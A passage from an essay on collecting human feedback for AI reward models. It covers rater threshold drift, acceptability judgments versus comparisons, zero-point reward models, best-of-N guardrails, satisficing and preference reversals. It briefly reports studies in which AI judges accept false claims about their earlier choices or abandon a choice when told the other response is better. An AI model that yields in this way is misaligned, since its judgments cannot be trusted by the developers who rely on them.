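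Anchors may work better when raters see them among the ordinary items. Albrecht and Spektor report that in experiments published in 2022, Levari reduced or eliminated the shift by adding more extreme examples of the rare category. Range-frequency theory explains why. In the earlier calculation, the judgment of a response of quality 1.0 fell from 0.5 to 0.35 when poor responses became rare. If the rater also reads a few responses of quality −7, the range runs from −7 to 3 and the first response's range value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Its frequency value stays at about 0.2, so the judgment returns to 0.5.

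A developer can also use anchors to measure the drift and subtract it. If raters accept an anchor 62% of the time in one month and 38% in a later one, its log-odds have fallen from 0.5 to −0.5. The anchor's quality hasn't changed, so the raters' threshold must have risen by 1.0. Adding 1.0 to the log-odds of the later month's other responses puts them back on the earlier scale. With 100 labels on the anchor in each month, the estimate would usually be within about 0.6 of the true shift, so detecting a small drift takes many more labels. Raters might also recognize an anchor they have seen before, which is a reason to use several.

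Differences between raters are easier to handle. The developer can give each rater a separate threshold in the acceptance formula and estimate it along with the quality of the responses. In the example of the strict and lenient raters, adding the strict rater's threshold of 2 to the log-odds of −0.5 gives the true quality of 1.5, and adding the lenient rater's threshold of 0 to the log-odds of 0.5 gives the true quality of 0.5. To estimate the thresholds, the developer needs some responses that several raters have judged, since a rater who rejects everything may be strict or may have read only bad responses.

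The experiments support this correction. Levari and colleagues found that allowing each participant a different starting threshold significantly improved the fit of their statistical analysis in every task. Lyu and colleagues found that people's thresholds for "blue" varied more without feedback, although people could tell the colours apart equally well with or without it. But one threshold per rater doesn't account for changes in a rater's threshold over time. To correct for those, the developer needs a separate threshold for each rater in each period, and enough labels to estimate them all.

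Written standards are meant to give all raters the same threshold and keep it constant. The evidence that they do this is mixed at best. In the dot experiment, asking and paying students to be consistent didn't stop the shift, but those students had no definition of blue to apply. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave people written definitions and examples of two kinds of shape, rounded "Boubas" and bumpy "Kikis". People who started without feedback still widened the category of Boubas as Boubas became rare. Those who had first done the task with feedback kept the stricter standard they had learned.

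A definition of roundness leaves a lot to judgment, however. A standard for AI responses can consist of narrower questions, such as whether a summary contains a claim that isn't in the original document, which leave less room for the answer to depend on what the rater read before. Some evidence also suggests that people with firmer concepts drift less. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger, 2026), a study of 81 people, found that those who were more confident in their judgments before Boubas became rare made fewer false identifications afterwards. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making raters more confident would help.

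Correcting raters after each answer brings their thresholds closer together, but the feedback results suggest that corrected raters will start to overlook bad responses if those are rare. In a Harvard release carried by Medical Xpress (2018), Levari's co-author Daniel Gilbert said that being aware of the problem was not enough to prevent it and that no one yet knew what would prevent it.

In the original experiments, the control groups, whose mix of items stayed the same, did not drift. This suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the rater's effort. A developer could keep the mix stable by adding responses from older, worse models to each batch. If 4% of a model's responses are poor and the developer wants a third of the responses raters see to be poor, every 100 ordinary responses need 44 extra poor ones. That is a lot of extra reading, but less than reading a second response for every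 judgment.

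## The view that only acceptability judgments say what is good enough

Defenders of acceptability judgments think the most important fact about a response is whether it is good enough. Developers often need to know this to decide whether to show a response to a user, try again or pass the request to a person. They can't learn it from comparisons, because a rater's threshold for what is good enough cancels out when the rater compares two responses.

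The three responses from the first section, judged by the strict rater with a threshold of 1.5, show what is missing. The table adds a much worse model, whose responses are each lower in quality by 3.

| Response | Quality | Chance of a yes | Quality, worse model | Chance of a yes, worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.62 | −1.0 | 0.08 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.38 | −2.0 | 0.03 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.12 | −3.5 | 0.01 |

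The gaps between the responses are the same for both models, so a developer who collected only comparisons within each model couldn't tell the model whose best response usually passes from the one whose best response fails 92% of the time, however many comparisons they collected.

Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model fits the data equally well if a constant is added to all the scores for that prompt, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could give a score of 3 to the least wrong answer to a hard legal question and a score of 1 to a good reply to a greeting, and still fit every comparison. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing such a reward model on new pairs and on the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value.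 The constants don't necessarily affect a policy trained on the scores, because some training methods use only the differences between scores for the same prompt.

People often find neither response acceptable. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. About 17% of the votes were "both are bad". In the paper's model, a visitor rejects both answers if the better one falls below their threshold, and otherwise picks the better one.

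Across the whole site, the share of these votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved greatly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rising standards, the drift that defenders of comparisons warn about.

### Collecting rejections and discarding them

Some preference datasets also let annotators reject both responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", for when both responses were so bad that looking for a winner was pointless. Annotators could not call two responses equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

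The researchers dropped these answers before training. This is sensible if a reward model will learn only from preferences between responses, because a choice between two very bad responses is mostly noise. But it also removes the labels that could be used to find where acceptability begins.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor with more than 40,000 samples, goes further. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses, and the researchers dropped the pair if even one annotator chose "neither". If each annotator has a 20% chance of rejecting both responses to a difficult prompt, the pair stays in the dataset 51% of the time with three annotators and 33% of the time with five. A pair for an easy prompt that nobody rejects stays unless another filter removes it. The reward model is therefore trained on relatively few of the prompts on which every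 response is likely to fail.

### A reward model with a zero point

Rho and Lee keep the rejections and train on them. They start from the economist Daniel McFadden's models of how people choose among several options. A rater forms an impression of each response, which is its quality plus a random error. The outside option, "none of these", has a quality too, equal to the rater's threshold t for that prompt, and its own random error. The rater picks whatever makes the best impression. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of choosing response i from J responses is:

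P(choosing i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J))

Here R_i = r_i − t, the quality of response i minus the threshold. The outside option's score is t − t = 0, which gives the 1 in the formula because e^0 = 1. With a single response, the formula reduces to σ(r − t), the acceptance formula from the first section.

Fixing the score of "none" at zero determines the other scores. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a constant added to every response's score cancels. Here it would raise every response's score but leave "none" at zero, so the formula would predict too few rejections and no longer fit the data. For the strict rater, the first two responses in the table score 0.5 and −0.5. The rater chooses the first about 51% of the time, the second 19% and neither 31%. With the worse model, the scores are −2.5 and −3.5, and the rater chooses neither 90% of the time. The first response is still chosen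 2.7 times as often as the second, but the share of rejections now distinguishes the two models.

A developer can calculate a response's score, R, from the choices by taking the logarithm of how often raters choose the response divided by how often they choose "none". For the first response, log(0.51 / 0.31) is about 0.5. A score above zero means that raters accept the response more often than not. An individual choice is less informative. A choice of "none" counts against both responses, but a vote for the first doesn't show whether the rater would also have accepted the second.

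The zero point depends on the developer leaving the proportions of the answers alone. Engineers often rebalance a dataset in which one answer is rare, and with ordinary comparisons this does little harm, since it doesn't matter which response comes first. With an outside option it moves the threshold, as it did with Meta's heart reactions. Suppose raters choose "none" 10% of the time and each of two responses 45% of the time, and the developer resamples the data so that each answer makes up a third. The correction Rho and Lee give for this case is:

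log(0.33 / 0.45) − log(0.33 / 0.10) ≈ −1.5

Every response loses 1.5 points. A response with a true score of 1.0, which raters would accept 73% of the time, therefore scores −0.5, and the reward model treats it as unacceptable. A test on pairs wouldn't reveal the error. Rho and Lee advise developers to treat a high share of rejections as a sign that the model needs more training, rather than as an imbalance to correct.

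The formula also assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available, which is known as Luce's axiom. This fails when the responses are near-copies. Suppose raters accept a response half the time, which puts it exactly at the threshold, and a second response with the same strengths and flaws is added. Under the formula, the share of "none" answers should fall from 50% to 33%. But a rater who rejects the original will almost certainly reject the copy, so the true share stays near 50%. A reward model fitted to such pairs would therefore score both responses at −0.7, as if raters accepted them only a third of the time.

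Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that real choices depart from the axiom. In 1.8 million Arena votes, votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. In a second test, language models acting as judges chose among three answers. A near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled when the researchers pooled the prompts, but less so within a single prompt. This second effect was small, so the example above is an extreme case. Rho and Lee accept that similar responses would call for a more complex model.

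### Choosing the best of many responses

A missing zero point does the most harm in best-of-N sampling, where a system writes many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If all the responses are bad, the system still returns one of them. Even a reward model with a zero point can make this mistake, because its scores contain errors and each additional bad response is another chance for an error to push a score above zero. If a bad response has a 5% chance of scoring above zero, the chance that at least one of 32 does is 81%.

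Rho and Lee measured this with their own reward model. When they raised the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen response improved, but false acceptances (bad responses that scored as acceptable) rose from 104 to 210.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of responses grows. They collected scores on prompts where the model rarely succeeds and chose each threshold so that the best of N responses would be no more likely to pass than a single response had been at zero. In the 5% example, that means a score that only 0.16% of bad responses exceed. Their system, in its strict "guardrail" setting, works as follows:

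1. The model writes 16 responses, and the system returns the best one if its score is above 0.60.
2. If none passes, the model writes 16 more, and the best of all 32 has to score above 0.75.
3. If that fails too, the system can return nothing or hand the request to a person.

The guardrail cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it also withheld 548 acceptable responses, up from 74. For every bad response it stopped, it withheld about three more good ones, so it is worth using only where showing a bad response does more than about three times as much harm as withholding a good one. The reduction depended on the higher threshold. In a faster setting, the system stopped as soon as any response scored above zero, which took 22% less time but produced 225 false acceptances.

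The experiment used a narrow setting, in which a very small language model (270 million parameters) continued film reviews and "acceptable" meant positive in tone. A sentiment classifier, rather than a person, scored the text, and Rho and Lee added random errors of exactly the kind their formula assumes. They also used the same threshold for every prompt, although they argue for the method on the grounds that human thresholds vary. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for human raters.

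Comparisons can also set a zero point if one of the responses is an abstention. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes 1,220 preference pairs built from 100 questions, each paired with six versions of the retrieved text. If the text contained the answer, an attempt to answer was preferred to an abstention. If it didn't, the abstention was preferred to any attempt. A reward model that learns from such pairs scores each attempt relative to abstaining, so the abstention's score serves as the zero for that prompt. This is a reason to doubt that only acceptability judgments show what is good enough. But comparing an attempt with an abstention is close to judging whether the attempt is acceptable, much as Jeon and co-authors treat a punishment as a choice of what the person had expected.

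### Knowing when to show nothing

Code editors face this choice constantly, because they can always show no suggestion, and an unwanted one distracts the programmer. Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, its code-completion model, makes silence the better choice when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The same recipe works for any cut-off c. If an accepted suggestion earns 1 − c and a rejected one costs c, the average reward at an acceptance chance of p is:

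p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c

The programmer presses Tab if a suggestion meets their own standard, and the company sets a cut-off for how many rejections it will tolerate. Comparisons between two suggestions would reveal neither the standard nor the cut-off.

A simpler design adds a filter without changing the model. Jackson and colleagues describe Parth Thakkar's 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, another code assistant. Thakkar found a small model that calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score predicted acceptance. They preferred to train Tab itself not to produce poor suggestions. They used a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its behaviour and then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely.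 The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the next round of data within about two hours.

Cursor's new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate is 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changes. If programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The gain was almost entirely in suggestions that programmers no longer had to dismiss. This shows that acceptance data can teach a model when to show nothing, but other data might teach it too, since Cursor didn't test the new model against one trained on comparisons.

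JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) gives cleaner evidence about the threshold, because the company did not retrain the model that writes the suggestions. It added a 2.5-megabyte filter trained on logs of what programmers had accepted and cancelled. An accepted suggestion counted for less if the programmer then edited or deleted it. In tests, the acceptance rate rose by about 50% and explicit cancellations fell by about 40%, while the share of code that came from completions stayed the same. The filter could only show or hide suggestions, so the improvement came from better decisions about which ones were good enough to show.

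Acceptance is a poor measure of how much a suggestion helps, though. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time gets 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time gets 0.15, even though the function may save far more work. Cursor's actual reward takes size into account. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code.

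### Satisficing and approval-directed agents

The idea that a chooser might look for a good option instead of the best one comes from Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that standard theory required people to know all their options and rank every outcome, which they rarely can. He proposed a simpler scale on which an outcome is either satisfactory or not. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described the resulting rule, which he called satisficing. The chooser searches until an option meets their level of aspiration, then takes it.

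Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. To the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, Simon replied that the two offers may not arrive together. The seller often has to accept or refuse one offer before seeing the next, which requires a yes-or-no standard. If several acceptable offers arrive on the same day, the seller takes the highest. The seller therefore uses comparison to pick the best current offer and the acceptable price to decide whether to keep looking.

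The standard need not be arbitrary. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect from waiting. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the last day the seller must take the offer, which averages $15,000, so on the second day any offer above $15,000 is good enough. Half of the second day's offers will be above that, averaging $17,500, and otherwise the seller waits for an expected $15,000. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $16,250, which is the best acceptance price for the first day. A seller who doesn't know the range of offers can start with a high acceptance price and adjust it.

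Rho and Lee's guardrail follows a similar procedure, with batches of responses in place of days, but its threshold rises from one batch to the next, while the seller's price falls. The price falls because the seller is running out of chances and knows exactly what an offer is worth. The guardrail's scores are imperfect, so every new batch adds chances of accepting a bad response by mistake, and the threshold rises to compensate.

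Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents has no threshold, though it can look like a related idea. An ordinary goal-directed agent picks the action it expects to lead to the best outcome. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. "Approval" here means a score from 0 to 1, not a yes-or-no judgment.

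If two actions have expected ratings of 0.6 and 0.9, a satisficer with a standard of 0.5 may take the one rated 0.6, while an approval-directed agent takes the one rated 0.9. If the ratings are 0.1 and 0.2, the satisficer keeps looking, but the approval-directed agent takes the action rated 0.2 unless a safe action that the overseer would rate higher is also available, such as asking the overseer what to do. That action then serves as the outside option.

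One of Christiano's examples shows why the question put to the overseer matters. An agent can drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, or take a slightly slower route. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse.

| What the overseer's rating means | Expected rating, bridge | Expected rating, slower route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for any other | 0.99 | 0.01 |
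| 1 for any acceptable action, 0 for an unacceptable one | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An agent that learns which action is best takes the bridge, because the bridge is usually best, whereas an agent that learns which actions are acceptable takes the slower route, because that route is acceptable even if the bridge collapses. This favours acceptability judgments when a mistake would be disastrous. But the second agent would also take the slower route if the chance of collapse were one in a billion, since a yes-or-no rating doesn't reward saving time. Graded ratings solve both problems, provided the overseer's ratings reflect how much better or worse each action is.

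### Whether "good enough" leaves room for improvement

The bridge example points to the main objection to training on acceptability judgments: once a response passes, nothing rewards a better one. This is not strictly true with noisy raters, because the chance of a yes keeps rising with quality, but above the threshold it rises more and more slowly. Moving a response from the threshold to 1 unit above it raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 73%, while moving it from 3 units above to 4 raises the chance only from 95% to 98%. A rater who directly compares a response 3 units above the threshold with one 4 units above picks the better one 73% of the time. To rank the two as reliably from yes-or-no labels, a developer would need raters to read more than fifteen times as much as they would with comparisons.

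Human ratings on a finer scale lose information too. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score out of five. A developer who stopped at "acceptable", or even at "4 out of 5", would miss many improvements that people can see.

Simon answered that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce. He thought that in the long run this might even lead to the same choices as optimizing, once the effort of searching is taken into account. The rising standards on Chatbot Arena fit this description. A threshold that keeps pace with the models preserves the incentive to improve, but it also brings the drift described in the previous section.

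Developers can avoid the dilemma by setting thresholds for some qualities and maximizing another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea in this way. The researchers had a language model respond to prompts from a safety dataset and scored the responses with a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They also asked GPT-4 whether each response was harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring above −12 to be harmless, so the researchers argue that there is little point in pushing the score higher.

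Their method, SITAlign, chooses each next piece of text to make the response as helpful as possible while keeping expected harmlessness above a threshold. Harmlessness affects the choice only when the response would otherwise fall below the threshold. In GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties was 22.3% higher than that of a leading method that combines the two qualities in a weighted sum.

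The harmlessness scores alone did not show where harmlessness began, and the researchers needed GPT-4's yes-or-no answers only to find that cutoff. A developer could use comparisons to rank responses and a smaller set of acceptability judgments to find the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable ones. If the same cutoff worked for every prompt, 100 yes-or-no labels on responses near it would usually locate it to within about 0.4 on the quality scale. But comparisons determine each prompt's scores only up to a separate constant, so a cutoff that is right for film reviews may be wrong for medical questions. The developer would then need acceptability judgments from every kind of prompt where the decision matters.

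## The view that the question shapes the preference

The previous three views assume that a rater has an opinion of a response before being asked, and they disagree about which question measures that opinion best. The most sceptical view holds instead that people form part of their preference while answering, because the question affects which considerations come to mind. Each format would then create its own training target, even with careful raters, fixed thresholds and unlimited labels.

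### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value, which is the average amount a bet would pay if someone played it many times. One bet in each pair was safer, and the other offered a bigger prize at longer odds. This was one of the pairs:

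| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The bets and sales were imaginary. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time.

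Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people asked to price a bet start from the prize, because it is already in dollars, and then adjust downward too little. Some people multiply the prize by the chance of winning and ignore the possible loss. That rule values the safer bet at $3.96 (0.99 × $4) and the riskier one at $5.28 (0.33 × $16). A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize influences it less.

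A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and 66 people, supports this explanation. People were more likely to price the riskier bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes did not predict which bet they chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses strongly predicted their choices (0.82) but not their prices. This pattern is expected if changing the question changes the weights people give to an option's features, as in the earlier example of a rater who weighs accuracy and warmth differently in the two formats.

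Noise alone can't explain the reversals. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet in a share p of cases, that p is the same in both tasks, and that they make random errors in each task, at whatever rate. The first experiment's results would then require p(1 − p) to equal 0.295, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. Indifference is also a poor explanation, because students who reversed had reported original preferences as strong as those of students who didn't.

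In the third experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money after choosing and pricing each one three times. In 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with one of the men, who had chosen a safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points, but whose final price for the riskier bet was 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, exchange it for the safer one he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points each time without playing either bet.

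The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 men and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after hearing how the inconsistency could lose them points, but two refused. These results might mean that most people have a settled preference they can find by reflecting, but the interviewer pressed harder on those who resisted, so some may have just given in.

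### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

Economists had reason to doubt these results, since standard theory assumes that a person's preferences don't depend on how someone asks about them. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) said they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected the reversals to vanish or become much rarer with stronger incentives and stricter controls. The reversals persisted, and many later experiments have reproduced them.

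In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tried to find out which answer was responsible. Their method was to bring in a sure sum of money. Suppose a person chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier bet at $7. The researchers can then offer $5 against each bet, and there are three ways to explain the reversal:

1. The person prefers the riskier bet to $5, and $5 to the safer bet. Their choices then form a cycle, and their prices are consistent with it.
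2. The person prefers $5 to the riskier bet, so the price of $7 was too high.
3. The person prefers the safer bet to $5, so the price of $4 was too low.

Tversky and his co-authors concluded that people mostly overpriced the riskier bet and sometimes underpriced the safer one. Both errors can occur at once. Cycles accounted for perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect.

In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) point out a weakness in that study. Its payments depended only on which bet a person priced higher, so people had little reason to state exact values. In Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment, 184 people chose repeatedly between a bet and sums from £4 to £11. The researchers used these choices to estimate the sum each person found as attractive as the bet. Participants also used a slider to state each bet's value directly, and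 chose between the two bets eight times.

| | Riskier bet: 25% chance of £50 | Safer bet: 80% chance of £12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | £12.50 | £9.60 |
| Average value inferred from choices | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Average value stated directly | £18.32 | £8.87 |

Only 13 of the 184 people showed a reversal when their values were inferred from choices, compared with 118 when the stated values were used, and nearly all of those 118 reversals were in the usual direction. For 85 people, the typical stated value of the riskier bet was more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet they chose the safer bet all eight times.

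This result matters for AI training because deciding whether to accept a bet or take a sure sum instead is close to a yes-or-no acceptability judgment, with the sum as the threshold. In this experiment, the yes-or-no answers mostly gave the same order as the comparisons, and the conflict appeared when people had to produce a number. Preference reversals are therefore better evidence against numerical ratings than against acceptability judgments. However, a rater judging an AI response has no such sum to compare it with, and reversals between judging one thing alone and judging two side by side also occur without prices.

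Experience can weaken the reversals too. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, in markets and outside them, and Collins and James (2015) say the study reduced how often reversals occurred. This is limited reassurance about AI raters, who don't trade their judgments in a market or lose money when those judgments conflict.

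### Choosing one option and rejecting the other

Even two versions of a comparison may give different answers. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked some people which of two options they would choose and others which they would reject. One option was average in every way, while the other had both strong good points and strong bad points. Rejecting one of two options amounts to choosing the other, so the question shouldn't matter. But Shafir expected people to look for good points when choosing and bad points when rejecting, and so to both choose and reject the mixed option more often.

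His results fitted this prediction in eight problems. In one, about which of two parents should have sole custody of a child, 64% of those asked which parent to award custody to chose the mixed parent, and 55% of those asked which parent to refuse also chose that parent. These figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100%, apart from sampling noise, if the question made no difference.

The effect largely failed to replicate. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight problems to 1,026 people online. Two problems, both about lotteries, showed Shafir's effect. Two others showed the opposite effect, and four showed no clear effect. The average effect was very close to zero. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had also failed to reproduce the custody result. Shafir replied that the project had tested only one of his problems, that the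 meaning of the options may have changed since the 1990s, and that it hadn't varied the order of the options. The 2021 study addresses the first objection, but it used Shafir's original wording, so the second could still apply.

The table shows the share of people who favoured the mixed option in three of the problems. People who were asked to reject an option are counted as favouring the mixed one if they rejected the other.

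| Problem | Shafir, choosing | Shafir, rejecting | Replication, choosing | Replication, rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of a child | 64% | 45% | 54% | 53% |
| Two lotteries | 77% | 60% | 85% | 67% |
| Two election candidates | 21% | 8% | 9% | 29% |

Chandrashekar and colleagues found that their data better fitted another explanation, proposed by the psychologist Douglas Wedell in 1997. Wedell thought that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when choosing. This widens the lead of whichever option is already ahead. In the replication, the mixed lottery was ahead and did better when people were choosing than when they were rejecting, while the mixed candidate was behind and did worse.

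This is much less of a problem for AI training than Shafir's effect would be. In all seven of the replication's two-option problems, the majority favoured the same option whether people were choosing or rejecting. The question changed only the size of the majority, as a change in β would in the choice formula of Jeon and co-authors. In both the lottery and the election problem, the log-odds were about 2.5 times as large when people were choosing. A reward model trained on either kind of answer would therefore learn the same order, but with larger gaps between the options if it was trained on choices. The replication didn't test accepting or eliminating candidates from a longer list, which is a different task.

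### Raters who contradict themselves

Bets and custody cases are unlike most of what AI raters judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable preferences in two datasets of people's ratings of AI conversations and prompts. They argue that developers should ask whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine the answers. Some answers, which they call non-attitudes, come from people who have no opinion but respond because the task requires it. Others are preferences that people construct on the spot, which carry some information but change with the context. Others reflect a fault in the task, such as a confusing question. The rest are genuine preferences.

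In PRISM, the first dataset, the researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of them. In 44 of these inconsistent cases, the prompt and response were identical both times. One person gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed the "Hello" ratings as a non-attitude. They classed the Kanye West ratings as a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

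The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points within a pair, but 71% differed by 15 or less. Most answers were therefore fairly stable, although this part of the study used very few prompts.

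People who were less consistent also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that inconsistency is a bias and not just noise. The pattern may also arise because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters would mostly leave the strict ones, and the verdicts would change because the remaining ratings were higher overall.

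These data show that raters contradict themselves when they answer the same kind of question twice, but not that acceptability judgments and comparisons have different targets. To show that, researchers would need to ask the same people both questions twice and check whether answers differ more between the two questions than between repetitions of the same one. Langsford and co-authors made a similar check with sentences and found that changing the format added no extra variation.

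Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the wording changes, predicts what the person does and fits with their related views. They also accept that it can be reasonable to train on a preference that varies with context. For example, if a rater prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a quality gap of 1.1 to train on. They worry most about questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or offers the right kind of emotional support.

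### Secretly swapped choices

If raters form a firm preference when they compare two responses, they should notice when someone tells them they chose the other one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online. Each person read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each. For some pairs, the next page showed the chosen response again and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading saying they had selected it.

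People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

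The reasons people gave suggest that the blindness was less complete than the 9% implies:

| Reason given after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the response shown is not the one chosen | 9% |
| Fits the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a third of the swaps, people didn't object but gave reasons that fitted their real choice. They clearly defended the wrong response in only about a fifth of the swaps. Wu used language models to sort the reasons, with some manual checking. Professional raters might notice more swaps, because their tools often keep both responses in view, while the page in this study hid the other response.

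The experiment shows that people often don't monitor their own choices closely. It is weaker evidence that they had no preference to begin with, because Wu didn't ask them to compare the same pairs again. A person can choose the better response for good reasons and then trust a page that misreports the choice. In earlier work with faces, false feedback influenced people's later choices, which is some evidence of a deeper effect.

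Wu gave fifteen AI judges a similar test with 200 pairs of responses each. A judge picked a response and explained why, and the next message calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine judges accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The judges could still see their earlier explanations, which made the error easy to catch. When Wu had them state only their choice, acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen. The largest rise was for DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six judges still caught nearly every false statement.

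Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When judges were correctly reminded of their choice but told that the other response was much better and asked to reconsider, the median judge switched to the other response 91% of the time. This result covers thirteen of the fifteen judges, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. All fifteen are older than today's leading models. For these judges, the main danger was a prompt that hinted at the desired answer, which developers can avoid.

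Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. In the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% of the labels at random halved the average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses. Random reversals can shrink this gap without changing which response scores higher. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.0. If a random 20% of the labels are reversed, A still wins 64% of the time, though the gap shrinks to 0.57.

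Reversals do more harm when they depend on the responses than when they are random. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model's preference changed in 40% of the test pairs, compared with 20% when Wu reversed a random 30%. The AI judges were also more likely to accept a false statement when their first preference was weak. If people are also most easily influenced on close pairs, the way a developer asks the question could change the order of the responses that are hardest to rank.

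### Correcting for a known bias

A predictable bias is easier to correct because a developer can model it. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, people's stated values for the riskier bet averaged 2.8 times the values inferred from their choices. Dividing the stated values by 2.8 would make the averages match, but it would do little to make each person's two values match, because people who stated higher values were only slightly more likely to make choices that implied higher values (a rank correlation of 0.17).

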